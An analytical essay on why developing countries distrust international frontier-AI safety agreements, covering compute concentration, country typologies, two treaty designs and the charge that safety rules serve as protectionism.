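# Trust between developed and developing countries in international AI safety agreements

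## What is the trust gap, and which countries does it divide?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little help, and a small number of companies train them at great expense. Several governments and the United Nations have called for international rules on them. Most of the states that propose such rules have frontier developers or the money to buy their products. The rules would also bind states that have neither, including most of the low- and middle-income countries that negotiate through bodies such as the G77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN.

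The trust gap is the difference between what rich states say an international AI safety agreement will do and what developing countries expect it to do. Rich states present such an agreement as protection against dangers that cross borders. Many developing countries expect it to freeze the present division between those who build AI and those who buy it. The term applies even when that expectation is right, as when a government correctly foresees harm to its own industry.

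### Terms

An AI safety agreement is an international commitment, binding or not, to test, limit, report on or supervise frontier AI. For example, a state might promise that companies in its territory will test new models before release, or that nobody there will train a model above a certain size.

Most proposals of this sort rely on compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Because chips are physical goods, governments can stop them at the border through export controls, which restrict the sale of a technology abroad. In November 2026, for example, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand faced tighter US restrictions on advanced AI chips. The US aimed to close a loophole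 that Chinese firms had used, according to *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. For a country with no frontier developer, this is one of the few realistic ways to get a capable model under its own control. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the limits of this approach. Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data, so a ministry can adapt the model but cannot independently audit it. The ministry also needs chips and engineers to run it.

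### Four kinds of distrust

A government can distrust an agreement for at least four reasons, and it can hold any one of them without the others.

A developing country may suspect that an AI safety rule is meant to hold latecomers back. Limits on chips invite this suspicion because they can serve both safety and national advantage. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Although this case for winning a race comes from a think tank rather than a government, an official in a country outside the coalition who has read it will reasonably wonder whether the next limit on chips is meant to serve safety or national advantage.

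Distrust of promises is the expectation that promised help will not come. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building (helping a state acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use, test and regulate AI). Assembly resolutions are not binding, as Cai and Guan point out, so this one does not oblige any rich state to supply chips or training. A poor state that accepted testing duties now in exchange for a non-binding pledge of later help would take on a definite burden without being sure of receiving the help.

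Developing countries also object that they did not write the rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, observe that the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, are gaining influence without the inclusion of most of the countries they call the Global Majority (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania). Thailand is drafting an AI decree modelled on the EU Act. It had no vote on that Act, so the objection applies even though nobody forced the Thai government to borrow the rule and the rule may be a good one.

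The last kind concerns priorities. Countries complain that a rule ignores the risks they actually face. According to Okolo and Raji's summary, the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 sorts risks into four groups: environmental harm, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies; system failures, such as bias and data protection breaches; structural harm, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. Their summary does not mention loss of control over a frontier model. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argue more generally that the main AI risks facing the Global South come from old patterns of extraction and exclusion, and much less from the systemic failures that AI safety researchers in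 the North focus on.

These four are separate from public distrust of AI itself, though easily confused with it. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 world poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, but that poll predates ChatGPT and concerned the technology rather than treaties about it. Cai and Guan cite more recent survey data from Stanford University in which about 80% of Indonesians viewed AI positively, a share second only to China's. If anything, a government whose citizens are keen on AI has more reason to be wary of an agreement that might restrict it.

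These kinds of distrust call for different remedies. Money paid in advance would greatly reduce distrust of promises but do very little about distrust of process. A role in drafting the agreement would not, on its own, convince anyone who thinks the whole effort is a way to protect American companies.

### How unequally AI capability is spread

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and counts the chips China makes for itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, rich and poor. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on the same data. China has a larger share of the chips (about 18%) than of the computing power because it relies on weaker chips.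 The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones because Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, with a very wide margin of error.

An earlier count based on clusters of AI chips instead of trade data gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%, with Germany, Japan and France playing marginal roles. Compute therefore divides the United States and China from all other countries more neatly than it divides rich countries from poor ones. Most of Europe is on the same side of that divide as Kenya, though it has far more money to rent the compute it lacks.

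Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in a developing country may therefore belong to a company that is subject to the US government's authority.

Many places with cheap electricity are developing countries, but cheap power may not be enough to attract compute. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model covering 85 countries. Production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%, because chips make up most of the cost of compute and sell at world prices. Modest extra costs from unstable regulation, expensive finance or buyers' doubts about a host country can therefore cancel the advantage of cheap power. Distrust is evidently mutual, since customers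 in rich countries hesitate to send their data to places whose courts and contracts they do not trust.

Leading models come from even fewer places. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. Apart from China, no developing country appears in the breakdown. The list is hand-picked and weighted towards technical advances and heavily cited work, so it can miss smaller models that matter locally. Anthony and colleagues counted at least six language models built in India for Indian languages as of 2024. Of the 95 models on the 2025 list, 87 came from industry alone, and investment in that industry is also uneven. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States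 and $12.4 billion in China, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

Talent is the least concentrated of the three. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population, and China leads in publications and patents. According to Cai and Guan, India, which long lost AI specialists to other countries, is starting to attract more than it loses.

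There is also a more basic gap in internet access and computing infrastructure. About 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93% in high-income ones, and the whole of Africa has about 260 data centres of any kind, less than 6% of the American total. According to Cai and Guan, these gaps are why many governments care more about crop warnings and clinics than about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

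### Why developing countries are not one bloc

"Developing countries" covers states with very little in common on AI. China trains frontier models and sells cloud services abroad. India has a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, with more than 38,000 AI chips. Even if each of those chips matched an Nvidia H100, they would make up only roughly 0.2% of world capacity, which is equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have abundant capital and energy but buy their most advanced chips from abroad. Kenya has a successful mobile-payment industry and a national AI strategy, and about a third of its population is online. Fiji has no separate AI strategy and uses AI mainly for disaster warning, climate adaptation and public health, largely with support from UN agencies and regional programmes.

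Cai and Guan sort states into four types by what each can do and what it wants from AI governance. They judge capability by a state's infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and its aims by its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships.

- *Development-first* states have low to medium capability and treat AI as a tool for farming, health and schooling. Most members of the African Union belong here.
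- *Rule-balancing* states have medium capability and prefer voluntary regional guidelines, which let them avoid choosing between American, European and Chinese rules. The model case is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.
- *Sovereignty-shaping* states have enough market, money or diplomatic weight to push rules of their own. India and Brazil do it mainly through agendas and public digital services, the Gulf states through capital and data centres.
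- *External-embedding* states, such as the Pacific islands, lack an AI industry and regulators, and mostly adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies.

The table gives some of the indicators Cai and Guan used. The readiness rank, out of 195 economies, comes from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that scores how prepared governments are to use AI.

| Country | Type | Readiness rank | People online | Data centres |
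|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Sovereignty-shaping | 15 | 100% | 60 |
| UAE | Sovereignty-shaping | 19 | 100% | 57 |
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 65% | 296 |
| South Africa | Sovereignty-shaping | 65 | 78% | 64 |
| Mexico | Sovereignty-shaping | 77 | 83% | 65 |
| Malaysia | Rule-balancing | 38 | 98% | 115 |
| Kenya | Development-first | 68 | 35% | 19 |
| Uruguay | External-embedding | 55 | 92% | 10 |
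| Fiji | External-embedding | 108 | 75% | no figure |

The scheme is useful, but the numbers support it less well than the paper suggests. The paper describes a structural divide, with the sovereignty-shaping and rule-balancing states broadly inside the top 60 for readiness and a pronounced gap below them. Yet Uruguay, in the weakest category, ranks above South Africa and Mexico, and Kenya ranks above Mexico. The types probably capture ambition and diplomatic weight better than capability. The paper also covers only about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, a limitation it acknowledges.

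China is the largest omission from the four types, because Cai and Guan group it with the United States and the EU as powers whose rules spill over onto everyone else. That is fair in terms of capability. But China also sits with the G77 in UN negotiations, promoted the 2024 resolution on capacity building, and is the main target of American export controls. Other developing countries may see it both as a fellow victim of those controls and as another supplier they would rather not depend on.

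The typology also barely covers where a country sits in the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides that chain into 137 positions and distinguishes those held by a country's own companies from those merely located on its territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Swiss companies hold nine, but only one is located in Switzerland. Neither kind of link amounts to government control, but a state that hosts foreign chip plants has different things to lose from an agreement than a state with none.

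Cai and Guan also do not measure trust, so which type of country matches which of the four kinds of distrust can only be guessed. A Gulf state whose plans depend on imported chips might worry most about motives, Kenya about promises, and India, which wants to write rules, about process, though a state may well feel all four. The strongest developing countries, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, can argue for fair access on behalf of the whole South while competing for industry and influence of their own. Cai and Guan warn that they are "not necessarily faithful agents" of the South's collective interests. Fiji, for example, could have grounds to distrust a bargain that India struck on its behalf.

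## Would an AI safety agreement need developing countries?

Distrust among developing countries weakens an AI safety agreement only if the agreement depends on them for something. Apart from China, they train almost no frontier models. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examines whether such countries could still influence how the world governs catastrophic risks from AI. They probably can, but some of the ways people usually mention are much weaker than others.

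### How outsiders could weaken an agreement

The most familiar worry is that companies will move to countries with looser rules. If the United States required approval for large training runs, a developer could build its next data centre in a country that didn't. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions, and Encode Justice (2025), an advocacy group, cites this risk as a reason to include developing countries in AI governance.

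For most of those countries, the threat is currently hardly credible. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* reports that only about half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022. A company that moved there would have to bring its own chips and probably its own power supply. An American company would also still be subject to US law.

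The threat is more serious in India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. If the 38,000 chips in India's national programme all matched an H100 and could work as one machine, they would perform as many operations in under eight hours. In practice it would take much longer because the chips are split among several providers, but India evidently has enough hardware to matter.

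Open-weight models are a stronger reason to include developing countries, because people in any country can run them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They concede that nobody can now stop people from using the released models, and would only limit how far people can retrain them. However, it is still mostly American and Chinese companies that decide whether to publish a large model. A deal between the American and Chinese governments could therefore stop future releases, though it could not recall models already published.

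Small specialised models are an exception. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, gives the example of biological design tools, some of which could help someone build a biological weapon. These tools take little compute to train, so many countries may already be able to train them. If one government fails to stop a laboratory from publishing a dangerous tool, people anywhere in the world could get it.

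Developing countries get limited leverage from controlling minerals, energy and sites, because the main bottlenecks come later in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory. None of these firms is based in a developing country. If the Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped exporting cobalt, it would hurt battery makers long before it slowed AI training. Lokshin's cost figures suggest that cheap electricity doesn't give developing countries much leverage either.

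Developing countries that host part of the chip industry would matter more to an agreement. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow each chip through packaging, testing and assembly, and some of that work happens in Vietnam and Malaysia. Such an agreement would need both governments to open factories to inspection.

Votes in UN bodies currently give developing countries little leverage over an AI safety agreement. The G77 has more than 130 of the UN's 193 members, enough to carry or defeat a non-binding General Assembly resolution, but the United States and China don't need the Assembly's permission to sign a treaty. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that states at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future did not want ambitious new institutions and had little money for them. Votes would matter more within a treaty that gave each member a vote.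 *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposed UN treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit on training compute. If they decided by majority, developing countries could set that limit.

The last route is legitimacy, because states may comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Adan cites two failures led by major economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which seem to have faltered because exclusion created mistrust. These are not strong examples, because politics inside rich countries was much of the reason they failed. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Adan also mentions counterexamples. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation around the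 world, and a minimum corporate tax that began in the OECD and G20 grew to include more than 130 countries.

My reading of this evidence would be too generous if it treated legitimacy as worthless, though.

Legitimacy probably matters most when compliance is burdensome and hard for outsiders to see, such as prosecuting a local chip smuggler or passing on a tip about a hidden data centre. Most developing countries have little stake in existing rules. According to a 2024 UN estimate cited by Chesterman, about a hundred states were party to none of the seven main international AI initiatives.

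### The case for a small-group deal

Adan, who favours inclusion, explains why policymakers in rich countries often prefer small meetings. Small groups of similar governments agree faster. Most of the risk currently comes from the few states that host leading developers, and rules those states adopt can spread later. Chesterman's account of company power strengthens the case, because a few firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. If Washington and Beijing, which held talks on AI in 2026, could bind those firms, an agreement between them would cover nearly all frontier training without including any other developing country.

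A club of supplier countries could be almost as small. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together withhold most of what a newcomer needs to build a large AI cluster. China is the obvious alternative source, since it has an emerging chip industry of its own.

Adan's main political objection to excluding developing countries is that it would push them towards a rival coalition, probably centred on China, which has announced an AI study group within the BRICS alliance. This is a good objection to a Western-only agreement, but it is much weaker against one that includes China, because the excluded states would have no other frontier power to turn to.

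The case for a small-group agreement is convincing for the next year or two, but perhaps not for longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A US–China deal without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest country caught up. Judging by Stanford's count of notable models, that country would be rich, perhaps South Korea or France, so the first outsiders the deal would need are not developing countries.

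Developing countries become more relevant to an agreement as training requires less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a training run needs 100,000 H100s today, the table below shows how many chips would be needed in later years to reach the same capability in the same time. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily authorities could find a cluster of that size.

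| Years from now | H100s needed | Could authorities find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Yes, easily |
| 2.1 | 10,000 | Probably |
| 4.2 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 6.3 | 100 | Difficult below this size |

This estimate is rough because the threefold rate is a historical average. A single invention can bring faster progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, contributed about two years' worth on its own. But halting frontier development would probably slow the research that makes training cheaper. Still, unless progress slows a lot, a capability that only a few companies can reach today will be within reach of dozens of states in well under a decade.

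One reply is that the leaders in AI will have far stronger models by then and can defend everyone else. That might work against cyberattacks, since defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. It is less likely to work against biological weapons, where attack may stay much cheaper than defence, and it doesn't help if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control.

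### What two treaty designs ask of outsiders

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their November 2025 draft agreement would halt this progress for decades if necessary. Scholefield and colleagues' March 2025 conditional treaty would let development continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk.

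| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10²⁴ operations; prior approval above 10²² | Audits above a compute limit; a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | National AI safety institutes |
| Duties of a state with no frontier developer | Register clusters above 16 H100s, admit inspectors, police AI research | Make cloud providers report customers' use, help track chips, admit inspectors |
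| Non-members | No AI chips; sanctions, with force as a last resort | No provision |

Under the MIRI draft, a Kenyan university with three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to place them in a registered, monitored facility. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens (fragments of words) takes roughly 10²² operations. A Kenyan team training a Swahili model with more compute than this would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Adapting an existing model usually takes far less compute, so it would not need approval.

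In return, Kenya could keep using existing AI and buy chips with a presumption of approval. It would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the United States and China would fund. But it would have little say. The two powers could ignore any amendment it recommended, while any amendment they both supported would take effect for everyone. Kenya would also need the consent of both to import chip-making equipment.

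Staying out would be worse for Kenya. Members would refuse to sell it AI chips and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips, which include ordinary phone and laptop processors. If there were credible evidence that someone in Kenya was trying to build superintelligence, members could resort to sabotage or military strikes after other measures had failed. A state that joined and later left would have to give up its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

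Scher and colleagues therefore think that a lasting halt needs every country to comply, whether or not it agrees to the halt. They expect nearly all states to follow once the United States and China lead, partly out of concern about the risk and partly because of benefits and pressure. This may be too optimistic. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. AI chips may be easier to withhold than nuclear technology because so few factories can make them, but that advantage shrinks as it takes fewer chips to reach a given level of capability.

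The conditional treaty would require much less of Kenya, which has no frontier models to audit. Scholefield and colleagues say that the United States and China would have to join, but the treaty's weakness is that its provisions don't cover states that stay out. A developer could move a training run to a non-member, and members could detect it only through chip tracking and remote monitoring. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal, by Robert Trager and others, that would fill this gap by having certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives for joining, but include neither in the treaty's provisions.

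Kenya would also have no obvious part in setting the compute limit, since AI safety institutes would do that. The listed institutes are in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Some researchers have suggested regional institutes, which would help give countries like Kenya a role.

Where the limit is set matters a great deal for poorer states. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100s could reach the lowest of these limits in under a day but would need about 20 years to reach the highest. The lowest limit would therefore apply to university laboratories across the developing world.

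### Why developing countries might want an agreement

An AI safety agreement may be more important to developing countries than their participation is to the agreement. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as humans, which they expected within five to ten years. They exclude China from the Global South.

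They argue that existing weaknesses would leave many of these countries vulnerable to such systems. Economies that compete on cheap labour could lose call-centre and IT work first, as foreign companies automate it and bring it home, and factory work later as robots improve. Armed groups in regions that already have the most conflicts could obtain autonomous weapons from foreign backers or smugglers. Governments could use AI to watch and silence opponents where courts and data protection laws are too weak to stop them.

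Abungu and colleagues also expect people in developing countries to be easier to manipulate, because they report more trust in AI in surveys and have less schooling on average. Models trained mostly on Western data and feedback could further marginalize local cultures. AI that escapes human control could cause mass deaths or even extinction. Abungu and colleagues consider this especially unjust for people who neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

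They think national laws would not be enough, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. To their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. They want governments to set up expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press Western states and AI companies while development is still under way. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argues that global governance alone is insufficient and that African states need stronger regional and national responses. The two positions are compatible, because a national law can restrain a local police force but can't do much about a developer in California.

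Abungu and colleagues give developing countries good reasons to care about highly capable AI, but not necessarily to sign a particular treaty. Audits for misuse and loss of control would address mass deaths and some of the dangers in war, but a perfectly controllable model that put millions of call-centre workers out of a job would still pass. A halt would delay all six harms, but it would also delay benefits in health and farming, which the paper discusses only briefly. Governments and their citizens may also disagree about the risks, since a ruler who wants cheap surveillance will not count it as one.

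### Which agreements need wide membership

An agreement to test frontier models and report the results can start with the United States, China and a few other countries that host developers. Other countries can join when they have developers near the frontier. Until then, their absence does the agreement little harm.

Chip tracking needs only certain developing countries. Vietnam and Malaysia matter because of their factories, and India and the Gulf states because of the chips they buy. Fiji could stay out without much effect on tracking.

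A lasting cap on AI capabilities could begin with the two powers but would eventually need almost every country to join, perhaps within four to six years if training costs keep falling at the historical rate. Adan warns that early agreements can lock in features that make wider support much harder to win later, which is a reason to involve at least the larger developing countries from the start.

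Rules against publishing dangerous biological design tools need many countries to join immediately, because a competent laboratory in any country could release one.

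## Why might developing countries see AI safety rules as protectionism?

Protectionism means using tariffs, bans or standards to shield domestic producers from foreign competitors. A government disguises it by presenting the measure as a safety rule. In September 2026, when national leaders met at the UN in New York, several developing countries said they suspected disguised protectionism in AI, or raised similar worries.

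### What governments said in September 2026

Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI that week, up from 5 four years earlier, according to a Reuters report carried in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The UN's news service put the number of leaders who raised it at 135, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

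Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the plainest warning when he told the Security Council on 23 September that pacing (deliberately slowing frontier AI) "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this remark with those of about a dozen other governments, and *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026) gives a fuller account. Dar argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He did not oppose limits as such and wanted humans to control how fast AI capabilities grow, but he objected to a handful of companies and governments making that decision. Pakistan also has an alternative in mind, as a founding member of the World Artificial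 Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained mostly about its lack of a role in setting AI standards. Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, Dunya News reported. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka backed a proposed fund for capacity building and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt.

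In a speech read out by Vice President Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The speech discussed the danger of AI in war alongside its uses in health, schools and farming. But Tinubu is not against rules. Ten months earlier, another of his speeches, to the G20 summit in Johannesburg, had called for common standards, according to Nairametrics' *G20 Tinubu pushes for global ethical standards for AI* (2025).

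India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its goals. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted AI governed by rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape".

Of these five governments, only Pakistan's came close to accusing anyone of protectionism. The DR Congo and Barbados objected to the process, Nigeria objected to the priorities, and India claimed a freedom that a strict agreement might take away. UN speeches also commit governments to little, and ministers write them partly for voters at home. So the speeches show that the suspicion exists, but they are weak evidence that most developing countries share it.

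There is also evidence on the other side. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched together. President William Ruto of Kenya and President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa both signed. The Call makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
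2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Norway, Germany and Moldova. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Kenya and South Africa. No signatory came from the United States or China, which host most frontier developers.

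Kenya and South Africa gave the Call conditional support. It asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access", and its second demand promises expertise to every region. Three days later, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, still insisted that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Signing also created no obligations, because the Call is not binding and sets no thresholds. Even so, two of Africa's most influential governments endorsed mandatory testing in principle, so the suspicion is more about particular designs than about safety rules in general.

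### Kicking away the ladder

The argument behind Dar's warning is almost two centuries old. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List argued that Britain had built its industries behind tariffs and shipping restrictions, then preached free trade to everyone else. He compared this to someone who "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang extended the charge to today's rich countries, arguing that they press poor countries to adopt policies and institutions that the rich countries did without at a similar stage. American tariffs on manufactured imports averaged roughly 40–50% in the late nineteenth century, and the Netherlands had no patent law between 1869 and 1912.

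In AI, the argument is that today's leaders trained their early models with no licence, no mandatory testing and few limits on the data they could copy. A latecomer that must get a licence, pass tests and obey stricter data rules will find it harder to catch up.

The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang looked only at countries that grew rich, and did not check whether countries that stayed poor had used the same policies. The United States also had a huge internal market and mass immigration, so its tariffs may have contributed little. In a study of American tinplate, Irwin found that a tariff brought the industry forward by about a decade but cost consumers more than it was worth. Réka Juhász found better evidence for List in Napoleon's blockade of British trade. French regions that the blockade shielded more from British competition mechanised their cotton spinning faster.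 Temporary protection can evidently help a new industry, but this doesn't show that the benefits usually exceed the costs.

Another weakness of the analogy with AI is that a dangerous model could hurt people anywhere, whereas a country that protects its steel mills mostly burdens its own consumers and foreign rivals. The fact that the leaders once took a risk is not a good reason for everyone else to take it too. The ladder argument is much more convincing when a rule binds newcomers but lets the leaders keep what they gained when no such rule applied to them.

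### Fixed compliance costs

Some safety costs depend little on a company's size. A developer with few customers may need the same security staff, outside evaluators and lawyers as one with millions. The burden is the fixed cost divided by annual revenue (*F/R*), so it rises as revenue falls. The table assumes an illustrative cost of $2 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
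|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $10 million | 20% |

The smallest developer bears 500 times the burden of the largest. Real costs would not all be fixed, since the largest developer has more models to test. But even if it spent ten times as much, its burden would be 0.4%, one-fiftieth of the smallest developer's.

Evidence from privacy law suggests that regulation can favor larger companies even when nobody intends it to. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites dropped smaller technology suppliers soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

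A revenue threshold fixes most of the problem. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under that threshold, the $10 million developer in the example pays nothing, and no covered developer pays more than 0.4% of its revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a threshold based on it alone would exempt a laboratory that has billions from investors but no product to sell.

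### Limits on capability

An agreement might forbid any model much more capable than today's best. If, on an invented scale, the leaders are at 100, the limit is 110 and an Indian developer is at 60, the leaders can advance by 10 points and the Indian developer by 50. The limit would give the Indian developer a chance to catch up, which it might never get in an open race, even though it looks like a way to keep the leaders ahead.

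But it could not overtake the leaders, who would keep their customers, chips and experienced staff. They would also strongly influence when the limit took effect. A company that proposes a halt just after pulling ahead invites the suspicion Dar described, even if its fears are sincere.

Limits on training compute can be harsher for latecomers. The MIRI draft would cap new training runs well below the size of DeepSeek-V3's but leave existing models in use. An Indian company could not train its own equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, while the Chinese developer could keep offering the original. Of the proposals considered here, this one most closely matches List's ladder. The leaders would also give up a great deal, since the draft would stop their next generation of models, but they would already have more advanced models than the latecomers.

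### Limits on open-weight models

Restrictions on publishing model weights would hurt developing countries mainly as users. A Kenyan hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can adapt it to Swahili, keep patient records in the building and continue using the model if a foreign supplier withdraws. If developers could no longer publish capable models, the hospital would have to rent access from a company abroad. Companies that sell access would gain customers, whatever the motive for the rule.

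At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems to strengthen trust and transparency, according to *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. At the same summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance argued that restricting AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space". The protectionism charge therefore also comes from outside the developing world. Vance made it against regulation in general, while representing the country with most of the incumbents.

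The safety case for some limits is nevertheless serious, because nobody can recall published weights and users can strip out the safeguards. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, acknowledges both the danger of removing safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but does not specify where limits should begin (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A limit on only the few most dangerous models would do the Kenyan hospital little harm at first, but the harm would grow as closed models improved and the open ones did not.

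### Foreign licences and tests

LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, makes the broadest case against licensing. LaForge argues that licences for AI models and heavy reporting duties might suit the EU or China, but in countries such as Kenya or Brazil they could stifle startups, slow the adoption of AI and create human rights risks. LaForge also thinks that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, would entrench incumbents from rich countries. The article does not estimate the size of these harms, and Kenya and South Africa have since signed a call to explore an international institution. It does show that rule-making has been lopsided, as two-thirds of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 came from the United States, Europe or China and only 7% came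 from Latin America and Africa.

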